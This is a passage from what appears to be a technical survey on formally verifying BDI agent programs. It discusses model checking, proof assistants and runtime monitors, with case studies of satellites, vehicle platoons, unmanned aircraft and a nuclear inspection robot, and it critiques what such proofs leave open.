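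The theorem falls far short of showing that the market works, because a sale that transferred the item but never charged the buyer would still leave both lists the same length. Lean also does not check the exact program that runs. Mendez and Kampik claim but do not prove that the translation into Scala is sound, and the proofs do not cover any Java libraries that the program uses. The Scala version also uses ordinary integers, which stop at about two billion, while Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit.

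Above all, the verified part contains no agent, and so no beliefs, goals or plans. Mendez and Kampik leave agents' reasoning cycles to future work.

### Checking a recorded run

Mendez and Brännström (2026), in *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, also use Soda, but their program checks each step in a finite record of states and actions against a set of rules. A rule might forbid an action in certain states or require an action to have a certain effect. In their example, an informed person must not share a lie, so a record in which one does is invalid. The record becomes valid when they limit the rule to people who feel no conflict between their beliefs and actions, and add to the record that this person feels such a conflict.

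They prove on paper that the check always finishes and that the work it takes is proportional to the number of rules times the length of the record. Neither result concerns the behaviour of an agent program. The method does not generate runs, so it cannot show that a program has no bad runs.

It could be useful as a test oracle. Given the rule "an agent at the station without its bicycle must not cycle", it would flag any recorded run in which the go-home agent made that mistake, but a tester would still have to produce the run.

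### How these methods compare with AJPF

| | AJPF | CAN in bigraphs | Proof assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the result is about | the program's own code, on an AIL interpreter | the program under CAN's published rules | a formal model of the agent, or Soda code that also runs as Scala |
| Infinitely many states | no | no; the model excludes recursive plans | yes, by induction |
| What is automatic | the search | the translation and the search | checking the proof, but usually not finding it |
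| What people must supply | a property and an environment model in Java | a property, and the conditions and effects of every action | definitions, properties and proofs |
| Failed plans | whatever the interpreter does | the agent may try other applicable plans in any order | no retrying in GOAL or in the market example |

AJPF is closest to the software an engineer would deploy. CAN-verify can step through a program, but it only records the outcomes of actions and cannot carry them out. A team with an agent in Jason would have to rewrite it in CAN, and the proof that the bigraph model matches CAN would not cover mistakes in the rewriting. This weakness led AJPF's developers to abandon translation. CAN-verify is more useful during design, when a programmer wants to know whether a set of plans can work before choosing a platform.

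### Are deductive tools practical yet?

Winikoff and Cranefield doubted that deductive tools would be both usable and applicable to real systems. Later work gives little reason to disagree. Most programmers take for granted that an update preserves the length of a list, but the proof takes about 20 lines of Lean. Mendez and Kampik acknowledge that even such simple facts take some effort to prove, and that much more work is needed before the approach is useful to software engineers. CAN-verify is far easier to use, but it is a model checker, so its success does not resolve the doubt about deductive tools.

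Even if proofs took less work, proving that a BDI agent recovers from a failed plan would still require defining in the proof assistant how the agent selects plans, what it records about failed ones and how it interleaves its intentions. CAN's rules already define most of this on paper. A sensible next step would be to translate them into Lean or Isabelle, which could then check the 18 lemmas that Archibald and colleagues proved by hand.

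## What has been proved about agents that control vehicles and robots?

Researchers have used AJPF to check agents for satellites, cars, aircraft and a nuclear inspection robot. In each case, the agent makes the larger decisions that a pilot or driver would otherwise make, while conventional software steers, keeps the machine balanced and processes the sensor data. Engineers can therefore check the decisions separately from the rest of the software.

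### An agent on top of a controller

Dennis and colleagues divided the software for their satellites into four parts, because a BDI language is poorly suited to adjusting a thruster many times a second and a feedback controller is poorly suited to deciding what to do when the thruster breaks.

| Part | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning engine | the Gwendolen agent, which chooses what to do | switch to the other fuel line |
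| Abstraction engine | turns measurements into beliefs, and decisions into commands | a drop in fuel pressure becomes "thruster x is broken" |
| Continuous engine | does calculations on request | work out a path to a new position |
| Physical engine | runs the feedback controllers | keep the satellite on the path |

AJPF checks only the reasoning engine. Everything the agent learns from its sensors comes through the abstraction engine, so an engineer can read its code and list every belief it could supply. The environment model then does not need to simulate physics. Each time the agent acts, the model can supply any combination of these beliefs, including some that working sensors would never produce.

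The engineers prove that the agent never believes that something bad happens, which is more modest than proving that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues think the most important question is whether the agent ever deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe, particularly when it replaces a human operator and the control system is already trusted.

Engineers can extend a proof about an agent's beliefs to the real world by adding assumptions. In a small example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. A separate logic prover then derived that the robot finds the person, assuming that its sensors are accurate, its motors take it where it believes it is, and the person stays still. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because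 the person could move to a square the robot has already searched.

The agents in the following table all share the basic idea of separating decisions from control, but they got to very different stages.

| System | What the agent decides | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in formation | where to go and how to respond to a broken thruster | simulation and a hardware test facility on the ground |
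| Adaptive cruise control | when to accelerate, brake or change lane | a simple simulation |
| Vehicle platoon | when to join or leave | a driving simulator and outdoor rovers |
| Unmanned aircraft | how to fly within the rules of the air | simulation |
| Aircraft in an emergency | which of several bad plans to follow | example scenarios |
| Nuclear inspection robot | when to stop | simulation and a laboratory |
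| Robot that explains itself | where to go, with reasons | nowhere; a design only |

There appears to be no report that any of them has entered regular service.

### Satellites and the faults that tests missed

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes, and a ground station can communicate with it for only 5 to 15 minutes each time it passes overhead. The satellite therefore has to deal with many problems on its own. In the study by Dennis and colleagues, each satellite had to take up a position in a formation and switch fuel lines if one ruptured.

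The team had written and tested this agent before verifying it. In simulation, a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures at chosen moments. In the test facility, engineers moved the satellites off course to see whether they recovered.

One of the properties AJPF proved is that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position in the middle of a line, provided that:

- it receives a plan whenever it asks for one;
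- following the plan takes it to the right place;
- changing the fuel line repairs a broken *x* thruster;
- no break in that thruster forces it to abort.

In this check, the other two thrusters could not break. When all three could break, Dennis and colleagues proved a weaker result without the assumptions about repair. If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken.

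Model checking also revealed situations that the agent's plans did not handle. In one, a thruster broke after the agent had aborted the manoeuvre. In another, a thruster was reported broken again just after the agent had repaired it. The team added plans for both. Such cases depend on information changing very quickly, so a tester who injects one failure at a time could easily miss them. These findings are good evidence that model checking can find faults in a program that has passed tests on hardware, although Dennis and colleagues do not estimate how often the faults would have mattered in orbit.

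### Cruise control and a proof in two parts

The cruise control example shows how a proof about an agent can be combined with a proof about physics. Loos and colleagues had already used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars do not collide if each accelerates freely only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front. The safe distance allows for both cars' speeds and braking, and for the following car's reaction time.

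Their model defines which accelerations are allowed, but not which one a car should choose. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that makes this choice. It tries to reach the speed limit, but defers to the driver when the driver uses the pedals. A second version also follows the British convention of keeping left and overtaking on the right. The safe distance is calculated outside the agent, which receives the belief "safe" when the gap is large enough.

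AJPF proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes that this is safe. For the second version, AJPF proved that the agent changes lane only when it believes that the lane change is safe. The extra goals and road rules therefore do not lead the agent to break the restrictions that Loos and colleagues relied on. If "safe" is calculated correctly, their result about collisions can be combined with the result about the agent.

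The environment model allowed "safe" and the reports about the driver to appear in any combination, so the check covered reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time, which a faulty sensor could produce.

### Joining a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that travel close together, with a professional driver in the first and automatic control in the rest. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, wrote a Gwendolen agent that decides when a vehicle joins or leaves. To join in the middle, a vehicle goes through these steps:

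1. It asks the leader for a place in front of a particular vehicle.
2. The leader tells that vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres.
3. Once the gap is open, the leader sends its agreement.
4. The human driver of the joining vehicle changes lane.
5. Automatic speed control brings the vehicle to within 20 metres of the one ahead, and automatic steering takes over.
6. The vehicle reports to the leader, which has the gap reduced to about 5 metres.

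One safety rule is that a vehicle must not begin to change lane until the leader has confirmed that it may join. To check this rule, an engineer has to restate it in terms of the agent's goals, beliefs and actions. "The leader has confirmed" becomes a belief, because the agent knows about the message only through its beliefs. "Begin to change lane" becomes an action. With *f3* as the joining vehicle, and with shorter names than in the paper, the rule is

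Always (if G(*f3*, *in_platoon*), then (not A(*f3*, *change_lane*)) unless B(*f3*, *agreement*))

"*p* unless *q*" means that *p* holds until *q* becomes true, or forever if *q* never does. AJPF has no "unless" operator, but "*q* release (*p* or *q*)" means the same thing.

The statement that Kamali and colleagues report verifying is a special case, in which the agreement never arrives:

If always (G(*f3*, *in_platoon*) and not B(*f3*, *agreement*)), then always not A(*f3*, *change_lane*)

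This is the relevant plan in the agent's program, slightly simplified:

```
+!joining : {B agreement, ~B changed_lane}
    <-  manual_speed, manual_steering, change_lane, wait for changed_lane
```

Although the context condition requires the agreement, the property still needed checking because the program has several other plans for the same goal, and messages and percepts can arrive in many orders. AJPF explored these possibilities using one stand-in for messages and another for the vehicle's responses. Verifying the agent took around 12 hours.

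The special case leaves a small gap. A faulty agent that changed lane without agreement, finished joining and then dropped its goal would satisfy the formula, because it did not have the goal forever. The check should still catch this fault, because the agent keeps its goal until the leader acknowledges the new member, and AJPF also checks runs in which the leader never sends an acknowledgement.

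Another proved property is that if the agent has the goal of joining, is not yet in the right lane, and gets agreement after asking for it, it eventually starts the lane change. Together, the two proofs show that the agent chooses this action when it has the agreement and only then, but they do not show that the gap is open.

### Checking the gap and the timing

The gap depends on several vehicles, and AJPF was too slow to check them together. AJPF also cannot express that something happens within five seconds. Kamali and colleagues therefore used a second model checker, Uppaal, which works with *timed automata*, diagrams of states with clocks attached. They modelled a leader and three other vehicles, and reduced each agent to the messages and commands it sends and receives.

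Uppaal took less than three seconds to check these properties. It confirmed that when a vehicle is ready to change lane, the vehicle that has to make room has done so. It also confirmed that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50. The leaving times are puzzling, because the two steps of leaving, opening a gap (5 to 15 seconds) and changing lane (15 to 25), should take 20 to 40 seconds in total. The model may include a delay that the paper does not mention.

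Kamali and colleagues prove that results from AJPF and Uppaal can be combined, as long as no single property mixes time limits with beliefs and the Uppaal model accurately represents the agent program. They built that model by hand, then wrote formulas describing its behaviour without the timing and checked them on the agent's code with AJPF.

The verified agent lacks two procedures that a real platoon would need, one for coping with a temporary communication delay and one for breaking up the platoon if the delay persists. When the team added them, AJPF could not verify any property. The proofs therefore cover normal joining and leaving, but not the response to failing communications, when a wrong decision could be especially dangerous.

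The evidence from hardware is somewhat unclear, because the paper reports validation in the driving simulator TORCS and on Jaguar outdoor rovers but also describes moving the software to a real vehicle as work in progress. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about space. A vehicle has a "reservation", the stretch of road it needs to operate safely, and can make a "claim" on space in the lane it would move into. If it decides that the lane change is safe, the claim becomes a reservation.

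### Unmanned aircraft and the rules of the air

A natural way to check an agent that replaces a pilot is to turn the published rules pilots must follow into properties to verify. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues modelled a basic control system in Promela and used Spin to check it against a selection of the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rules. As in the early work on AgentSpeak, they checked a model, not the code that would fly the aircraft.

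They had to be selective. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), the rules run to some 15,000 words, many passages have more than one interpretation, and formalising all of them would not be practical. One of the rules they did formalise forbids an aircraft to taxi on certain parts of an aerodrome without permission. For a BDI agent, an engineer might write it as

Always (if A(*aircraft*, *taxi*), then B(*aircraft*, *has_permission*))

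In AJPF, A(*aircraft*, *taxi*) stays true until another action changes the environment. If air traffic control withdraws permission while the aircraft is taxiing, the formula for this rule becomes false immediately, before the agent has had a chance to stop. The English wording of the rule is ambiguous about whether that should count as a violation. An engineer who thinks it should not would have to write a different formula, for example one that requires permission only when taxiing begins.

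The work then moved from a model to an agent program. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) reports that a Gwendolen agent, verified with AJPF, controlled the later pilotless aircraft. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues combined model checking with simulation and presented the result as a proof of concept. The two methods complement each other because model checking covers every combination of inputs in a crude environment, while simulation covers a few flights in a much more realistic one.

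### Choosing the least bad plan

The rules of the air are little help when an aircraft must make an emergency landing and every available plan breaks a rule or puts something at risk. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster addressed such cases in 2016 with a system called Ethan. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), Ethan relies on earlier testing or verification to ensure that the agent's normal behaviour is acceptable. In exceptional circumstances, when the agent's own plans may not be enough, Ethan gets new ones from a separate planning system.

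The planner labels each plan with the ethical principles it would affect, for example if the plan is likely to cause a collision or would break the rules of the air. The BDI agent then chooses between the labelled plans. This keeps the planner, which is hard to verify, out of the final decision.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) gives the definitions behind this choice. An ethical principle is a statement that the agent considers it unethical to make false or allow to become false. An ethical policy is a finite set of these principles ranked by importance, possibly with ties. The agent favours plans that violate the fewest principles and the least serious ones. In one scenario, the aircraft could land in a field with overhead power lines. This risks damaging critical infrastructure and objects on the ground, which violates the highest-ranked of the policy's four principles.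 The agent should choose another landing if it would violate only a lower-ranked principle.

An agent whose options are all bad will do something unethical whichever it picks, so the property to verify is that it picks the least bad one. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the researchers checked the agent programs directly for properties such as this. Such a proof takes the ranking and the planner's labels as given. If the planner failed to notice the power lines, the agent could correctly choose the best-labelled plan and still fly into them.

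### Safe-ROS and an agent that only intervenes

In the previous cases, the agent decides what the vehicle does. In *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025), ordinary navigation software drives a robot, and a BDI agent only watches for danger and takes over when necessary. Safety engineers call such a component a *safety instrumented function* and use similar ones in chemical plants and nuclear sites.

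The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled vehicle that inspects a nuclear waste store. Its navigation software comes from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robotics programs that exchange messages. It estimates the robot's position from laser measurements and plans a path, but sensor noise or an error in the estimate can lead the robot too close to an obstacle. Benjumea and colleagues verify the agent that is meant to stop the robot if the navigation goes wrong, but not the navigation software itself.

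They chose one requirement: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. The whole agent program consists of a single plan:

```
+too_close : {True}  <-  stop_moving, +stopped
```

A Java program reads the laser measurements and gives the agent the percept "too_close" if the shortest distance is under 5 cm. The agent responds with "stop_moving", which sends a stop signal to a small Python program between the navigation software and the wheels. This program normally passes on each speed command unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces each one with a speed of zero.

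### What AJPF and Dafny proved

Benjumea and colleagues used a tool called FRET to turn the English requirement into a formula. They then wrote it for AJPF as

Always (if B(*agent*, *too_close*), then eventually B(*agent*, *stopped*))

AJPF proved that the agent satisfies this property, but the property replaces "immediately" with "eventually" because AJPF cannot express a time limit. The difference is important because a robot moving at one metre per second covers 5 cm in a twentieth of a second. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a timing check like the one for the platoon.

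The belief "stopped" also doesn't guarantee that the wheels have stopped. The plan adds this belief after sending the stop signal, so the property would hold even if the signal never reached the wheels. The proof establishes only that the agent always completes its plan once it believes it is too close.

The paper's printed code for the environment model supplies the percept "stopped" at random but never supplies "too_close". With only that code, the agent would never believe it was too close, and the property would hold even for an agent with no plans. The printed code is only an extract, so the full version may supply both percepts, but this is worth checking before relying on the result.

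AJPF does not cover the Python program, so Benjumea and colleagues rewrote its main logic in Dafny, a programming language in which each piece of code has a contract stating what it must do. Dafny's verifier tries to prove automatically that the code meets its contract for every input. It proved that the rewritten version outputs a speed of zero when a stop request is in force and otherwise outputs the navigation software's command unchanged.

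This proof concerns a hand-written Dafny model of the Python program, and the model differs in one respect from the paper's description of the program. According to the description, the robot can move again when no new stop signals arrive, but in the model a stop request stays in force until a message cancels it. If the Python program does resume after a period without stop signals, the proof does not cover the code that decides when to resume, and a lost stop signal could let the robot start moving again too early.

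### Testing the inspection robot

Benjumea and colleagues then tested the complete system. In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. The agent stopped the robot so often near walls and other objects that the team had to adjust the navigation software to avoid unsafe areas. Even then, the agent intervened several times, which shows that the navigation software needed supervision, at least in this setting.

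In the laboratory, the team placed cones and barrels around the robot, moved some from their mapped positions, and moved others while the robot was driving. They report that the robot stopped whenever it detected an obstacle within the limit. They do not say how many trials they ran, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often the system would fail. The tests do provide evidence about the sensors, the messages and the wheels, which neither proof covered.

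The prototype is also less independent than intended. A safety system should ideally have its own sensors and computer, so that one fault cannot disable both it and the system it supervises. Here the two share a laser sensor and a computer, although they use different programming languages.

The agent has one plan and no choices to make, so there was little to find by model checking. Benjumea and colleagues accept that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job. They justify the architecture by what it might do later, such as guiding the robot back to a door when stopping where it is would be dangerous. Such an agent would have to choose between plans and respond when one failed, so there would be much more to check. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and it has not been deployed at a nuclear site.

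### A robot that explains its decisions

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a larger role for the agent in the same kind of building. The October 2022 paper describes a design, not a working system. A BDI agent would make the robot's main decisions, and a second component, the Explainer, would record what the agent believed and why it chose each plan. All sensor information would pass through these two components so that the Explainer would have the information required to answer questions.

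The paper describes two imagined conversations with a rover that measures radiation in a waste store. In the first, an operator asks why it went to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B, and it replies that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B. In the second, an inspector asks why it cannot go to Waypoint X. To answer, the agent would have to try out the instruction without moving, find that no plan allows it, and explain that X is too close to a drum of waste.

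The second kind of answer could help an inspector test safety rules before the robot enters the building. It would probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle, and an AJPF proof that used the current Gwendolen interpreter would not automatically apply to the altered one. The paper suggests that AJPF could check that the agent eventually believes it has reached its destination, but it reports no such check or any experiment, and it leaves building the architecture to future work.

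## What does a proof about an agent's decisions leave open?

A property proved with AJPF usually concerns what the agent believes and chooses. A robot can satisfy the property and still drive into a wall if its sensors give wrong readings, the model is incomplete, the property is too weak, the computer malfunctions or the brakes fail. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, argues for such reasons that formal verification of agents, as researchers usually practise it, is too narrow to provide assurance on its own. His main example is a robot that fails after he proves it correct.

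### A correct proof and a robot that fails

The robot clears rubbish from a grid of squares, some of which have bins. For each square, it stores how much rubbish it believes is there, or "unknown". It uses seven short plans to decide when to look at a square, move, pick up rubbish, drop it in a bin and stop.

To prove that the robot finishes, Winikoff defines a number that measures the remaining work:

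(rubbish held ÷ 2) + (rubbish the robot believes is on the grid)

An unknown square counts as one unit more than the largest amount on any square, so looking at it always lowers the number. Picking up three units subtracts 3 for the square and adds 1.5 for the rubbish held, and dropping them subtracts that 1.5. Moving leaves the number unchanged, but every move takes the robot to a square where its next action lowers the number. The number therefore reaches zero, and then the robot holds nothing and believes every square is clean.

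The argument works only if the stored amounts match the real ones, and this assumption is missing from the proof. Winikoff ran the robot with amounts that did not match. These examples are for a square without a bin and a robot that can carry at least three units.

| Rubbish on the square | Amount the robot believes is there | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | never goes there, and finishes believing that the grid is clean |
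| 0 | 2 | tries forever to pick up rubbish that is not there |
| 2 | 1 | picks up both units, looks again and recovers |
| 3 | 1 | picks up all three, cleans the rest of the grid, then stops with an error |

The robot subtracts the amount it picks up from the amount it believed was there. In the third row this leaves −1, which happens to be the program's code for "unknown", so the robot looks again. In the last row it leaves −2, which no plan handles. The proof also assumes that the grid has at least one bin. Without one, the robot picks up rubbish and has nowhere to take it.

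An engineer can include such errors in the environment model. If the model allows somebody to remove rubbish after the robot has seen it, a model checker will find the robot's endless attempts to pick it up, and the programmer can add a plan that looks again when the robot has picked nothing up. The error in the first row is harder to fix, because the robot has no reason to go back to a square it believes is clean. It would need better sensors or a plan to inspect every square again.

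### When perception is wrong

Verifiers can also state what a proof assumes about perception and look for separate evidence that the assumption holds. Dennis and colleagues did this for their search robot, using a proof that assumes accurate sensors. Such evidence is much harder to supply when a neural network turns camera images into beliefs, because nobody can list all the images the network may receive.

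*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method that avoids analysing the network. It takes a model of the rest of the system and a safety property, and works out which sequences of network outputs could lead the model to violate the property. The remaining sequences form the *weakest assumption*, which restricts the network no more than safety requires. A monitor then checks the network's actual outputs against this assumption while the system runs.

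For example, a vehicle might be able to stop safely unless the reported distance to an obstacle drops from 50 metres to 5 between two readings. The monitor would detect such a drop. It would not detect an error if the network kept reporting 50 metres while the vehicle approached a wall, because that is an acceptable sequence of outputs. To detect this error, the system would need a second source of information, such as a laser.

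### When the environment model omits something

AJPF's developers recommend an environment model that allows every combination of percepts. A cruise control agent with four percepts (it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, the driver is accelerating) has 16 combinations. Such a model takes the longest to check, and some reasonable programs fail in it because of situations that should never arise.

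Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, let engineers restrict the model with statements close to English. A "when" statement allows one belief only while another holds, a "before" statement fixes the order in which two things first happen, and a "cause" statement links an action to its effect. They used two for the cruise control agent:

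- When the car believes that the driver is accelerating, it believes that this is safe.
- The car believes that the driver is accelerating before it believes that it is at the speed limit.

The property was that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. AJPF explored 7,378 states in 12 minutes 7 seconds without restrictions, and 2,947 states in 4 minutes 33 seconds with the two restrictions.

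That agent sometimes overrode the driver, since it let the driver accelerate only when this was safe. Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that the driver always had the final decision. For the new program, the property is true in the restricted model, where no driver keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions, but false in the unrestricted model, where such a driver prevents the car from ever braking. In a motorway simulator, a car running the verified program could still crash when the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions.

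### Monitoring the assumptions

Ferrando and colleagues detect when an assumption is false by using the same statements to generate a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks events against a specification while the system runs. For the "when" statement, the monitor moves between three states.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| not safe | conditions become safe | safe |
| safe | conditions become unsafe | not safe |
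| safe | the driver starts accelerating | safe, driver accelerating |
| safe, driver accelerating | the driver stops accelerating | safe |

An event that changes something but has no row in the table violates the assumption. In the simulated crash, the driver started accelerating while the monitor was in its "not safe" state, and the monitor logged an error at that moment. Checking each event takes a fixed amount of time, however long the car has been running.

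The table also shows that the assumption is unrealistic. In the last state, conditions cannot become unsafe until the driver stops accelerating, so a car ahead braking suddenly, an ordinary event on a motorway, would violate the assumption. The "before" statement is also doubtful, because it rules out a journey on which the cruise control reaches the speed limit before the driver has accelerated. The monitor should reveal such errors in testing, and the team can then correct the statement and run AJPF again.

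After deployment, an alarm from the monitor has to trigger a response, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or a separate failsafe system. Because the monitor detects a violation only as it happens, the failsafe has to act quickly enough to prevent harm. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) reports encouraging results from a similar method, although not for a BDI agent. The system, which was verified in Uppaal and had a monitor for its design-time assumptions, remained safe in more environments than those assumptions covered.

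*Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) repeats a common view that deciding what to monitor is the biggest obstacle to using runtime monitors. Generating the monitor from the proof's assumptions largely removes this obstacle, but only for assumptions that somebody has written down. The cruise control model has no percept for ice, so no written assumption covers ice and the monitor cannot check for it. The monitor also receives the beliefs that the software derives from its sensors, so if a sensor wrongly reports that it is safe to accelerate, the monitor does not detect the error.

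### When the specification is wrong

For the waste robot, an engineer might specify "eventually, all the rubbish is gone". Winikoff explains that this property is both too strong and too weak. Every program would fail it in some environments, because no robot can clear a square it cannot reach. But a robot that took ten years to clean a small room would satisfy it.

To avoid asking for too much, the specification can require success only where success is possible:

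If the starting assumptions hold and some sequence of actions would achieve the goal, then the program achieves it.

Even this can be unfair. If a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one, some action would win the prize, but the agent cannot know which. A fair specification would have to account for what the agent can find out, and Winikoff does not work out how to write one.

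Winikoff compares the program with the best possible solution to avoid requiring too little of it. If the shortest way to clean a particular grid takes 40 moves, an engineer might allow three times as many, or 120. But the engineer then has to know the best solution for every grid. Winikoff had not verified specifications of either kind, and expected them to be considerably harder to verify than an "eventually" specification.

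Winikoff describes research that introduces a fault into a model and then checks either that recovery always remains possible or that the system always recovers. A robot that could free itself from a corner but might never try would satisfy only the first, weaker property.

Formal tools can solve part of the problem. Kamali and colleagues used Uppaal to check time limits for the vehicle platoon because AJPF could not express them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language so people without formal training can compare them with what they need. A site manager who reads "the robot eventually believes that it has reached its destination" may well ask how long that takes and what happens if the belief is wrong.

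No tool can establish that a list of properties is complete, because the missing ones are those nobody thought to write down. Simulation can help, because a person who sees a traffic controller turn every light green will recognise the mistake even if no property forbids it.

### Errors in the interpreter, Java or the hardware

AJPF checks both the agent program and its interpreter on JPF's virtual machine, but the deployed agent runs on an ordinary virtual machine, on top of an operating system and a processor.

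Winikoff gives an example from Java's library. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the part that could contain it. Programmers had relied for years on a version with a published proof. To find the middle, it added the positions of the two ends and halved the result. In a list of more than about a billion items, this sum can exceed the limit of Java's usual integer type and become negative. The proof had assumed that integers have no such limit.

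AJPF uses Java's actual arithmetic, so it could in principle find a fault of this kind, but only if the environment model led the agent to handle numbers that large, which would usually make the check impossibly slow. A single test with a huge list would reveal the fault immediately. Winikoff therefore wants engineers to combine proof with testing, and quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about code he had "only proved" correct, not tried.

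Engineers can use components that others have already assessed for the layers below the agent. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the operating system and container software on their inspection robot have not been formally verified to functional safety standards. They suggest using a safety-certified operating system, or safety software that runs directly on the hardware. Neither would protect the robot if its processor failed, so it would also need a second, independent computer.

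### When actions do not have their expected effect

A BDI plan can move on to its next step even if an action has failed. The agent on the inspection robot records that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the stop signal, while the wheels may still be turning. A simple improvement is to base that belief on a speed sensor and have the environment model include the possibility that the robot keeps moving. AJPF would then show whether the agent has a plan for brake failure.

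A monitor can also check a proof's assumption that an action works. In Ferrando and colleagues' system, a "cause" statement requires the expected belief to follow the action before any other relevant event. If the agent brakes and then performs another action before it perceives that it is slowing down, the monitor reports a violation. This test is strict for actions that take time. A car does not slow down instantly, so the monitor can report a violation even when the brakes work.

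Over a long mission, the effect of an action can also change permanently. For example, a rover with a worn wheel may need twice as long to cross the same distance. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) proposes that the agent keep a model of itself, including what each action does and how long it takes. When an action stops working as described, the agent would learn a new description and adapt its plans. This design is preliminary and has not been tested.

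Such an agent would also undermine its own proof, because the proof applies to the old descriptions. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* warns that when an agent learns, some properties may be difficult or impossible to check fully, even if engineers repeat the check after each change. Where they can repeat it, how long a delay is acceptable depends on what the agent controls. AJPF took between ten seconds and about 80 minutes to check the satellite agents. A satellite that can wait safely might tolerate such a delay before using a new plan, but a car in traffic could not.

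### Linking evidence about different parts

No single method covers all these gaps, so verifiers divide the system into parts and choose a suitable method for each. The inspection robot shows how the parts have to be linked.

| What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| if an obstacle is too close, the agent believes it | tests in simulation and the laboratory |
| if the agent believes it, the agent sends a stop signal | AJPF |
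| the signal arrives | tests |
| if it arrives, the software outputs a speed of zero | Dafny, on a model of the code |
| if the speed command is zero, the wheels stop in time | tests |

Each result in the argument must establish what the next one assumes. If the proof about the agent shows only that it eventually sends a stop signal, but the wheels need the signal within a twentieth of a second, the argument has a gap even if every result is correct.

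Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot's sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000, its brakes fail once in 10,000 times, and its unverified agent makes the wrong choice once in 500. The robot would then fail to stop for about 3.1 obstacles in every 1,000. If verification removed every wrong choice, the figure would fall to about 1.1. The remaining failures would come from the sensor and the brakes, so further work on the agent could not reduce them.

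Dividing the system also makes testing easier. A tester can place obstacles at known distances and check the sensor's reports. About 3,000 correct reports in a row would be good evidence that the sensor misses fewer than one in 1,000 obstacles under those conditions. The tester doesn't have to judge the agent's behaviour, and the result still holds after a programmer adds a plan.

Tests of the complete system are still necessary because they can show that the assumptions linking its parts are wrong. The crash in the cruise control simulator showed this even though the proof was valid. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Michael Fisher describes the evidence for an agent's decisions as strong, but for the whole system he recommends several techniques that can support one another. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) also combines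 runtime monitors with other formal methods and simulation.

### Is it enough to prove decisions?

More fundamentally, Winikoff questions whether program errors are the right target. He cites an analysis of roughly 1,100 accidental deaths related to computers up to 1992. Poor interaction between people and computers caused over 90% of them, often because of badly designed interfaces or failings in an organisation. Physical faults such as electromagnetic interference caused another 4%, and software errors no more than 3%. If these proportions still hold, making every program match its specification would prevent very few such deaths. Winikoff concludes that verification must cover the people and organisations around an agent as well as its program.

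The figures are old, and 28 of the 30 deaths came from a single failure of a Patriot missile system. They also describe a period when people made most of the important decisions. When an agent replaces a pilot or driver, some mistakes that investigators would once have attributed to a person become mistakes in a program. For example, the satellite agent had no plan for a thruster that broke after the agent had abandoned a manoeuvre. On a crewed spacecraft, an astronaut might have made the corresponding mistake. Verification could therefore probably prevent a larger share of accidents in autonomous systems than these figures suggest, although nobody seems to have measured it.

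Verifiers also reply that they do not claim to prove physical outcomes. Nobody can prove that a real street will behave like a model, but a tool can examine an agent's program in full. Dennis and colleagues observe that much can be verified about an agent without reference to its environment. People judge human decisions in a similar way, and would blame a pilot who knowingly flew too low but not one who followed the correct procedure with a faulty altimeter. A proof that an agent never chooses what it believes to be dangerous addresses the first kind of accident.

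This is a good defence of what verifiers do, but it does not refute Winikoff. He accepts that formal methods have a key role and objects to treating their results as assurance for the whole system. The waste robot chose correctly, given its beliefs, when it left rubbish on a square it believed was clean, but its owner would still regard the job as unfinished.

### How a proof could count towards certification

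In aviation, healthcare and other fields where failures can be serious, engineers often have to verify a system against a regulator's essential requirements. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues) describes this as part of certification. A proof about an agent naturally suits requirements about what an operator may decide. For example, "Do not taxi without permission" can be stated as a property of the agent's beliefs and actions. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021) address the wider problem of developing a framework for certifying reliable autonomous systems.

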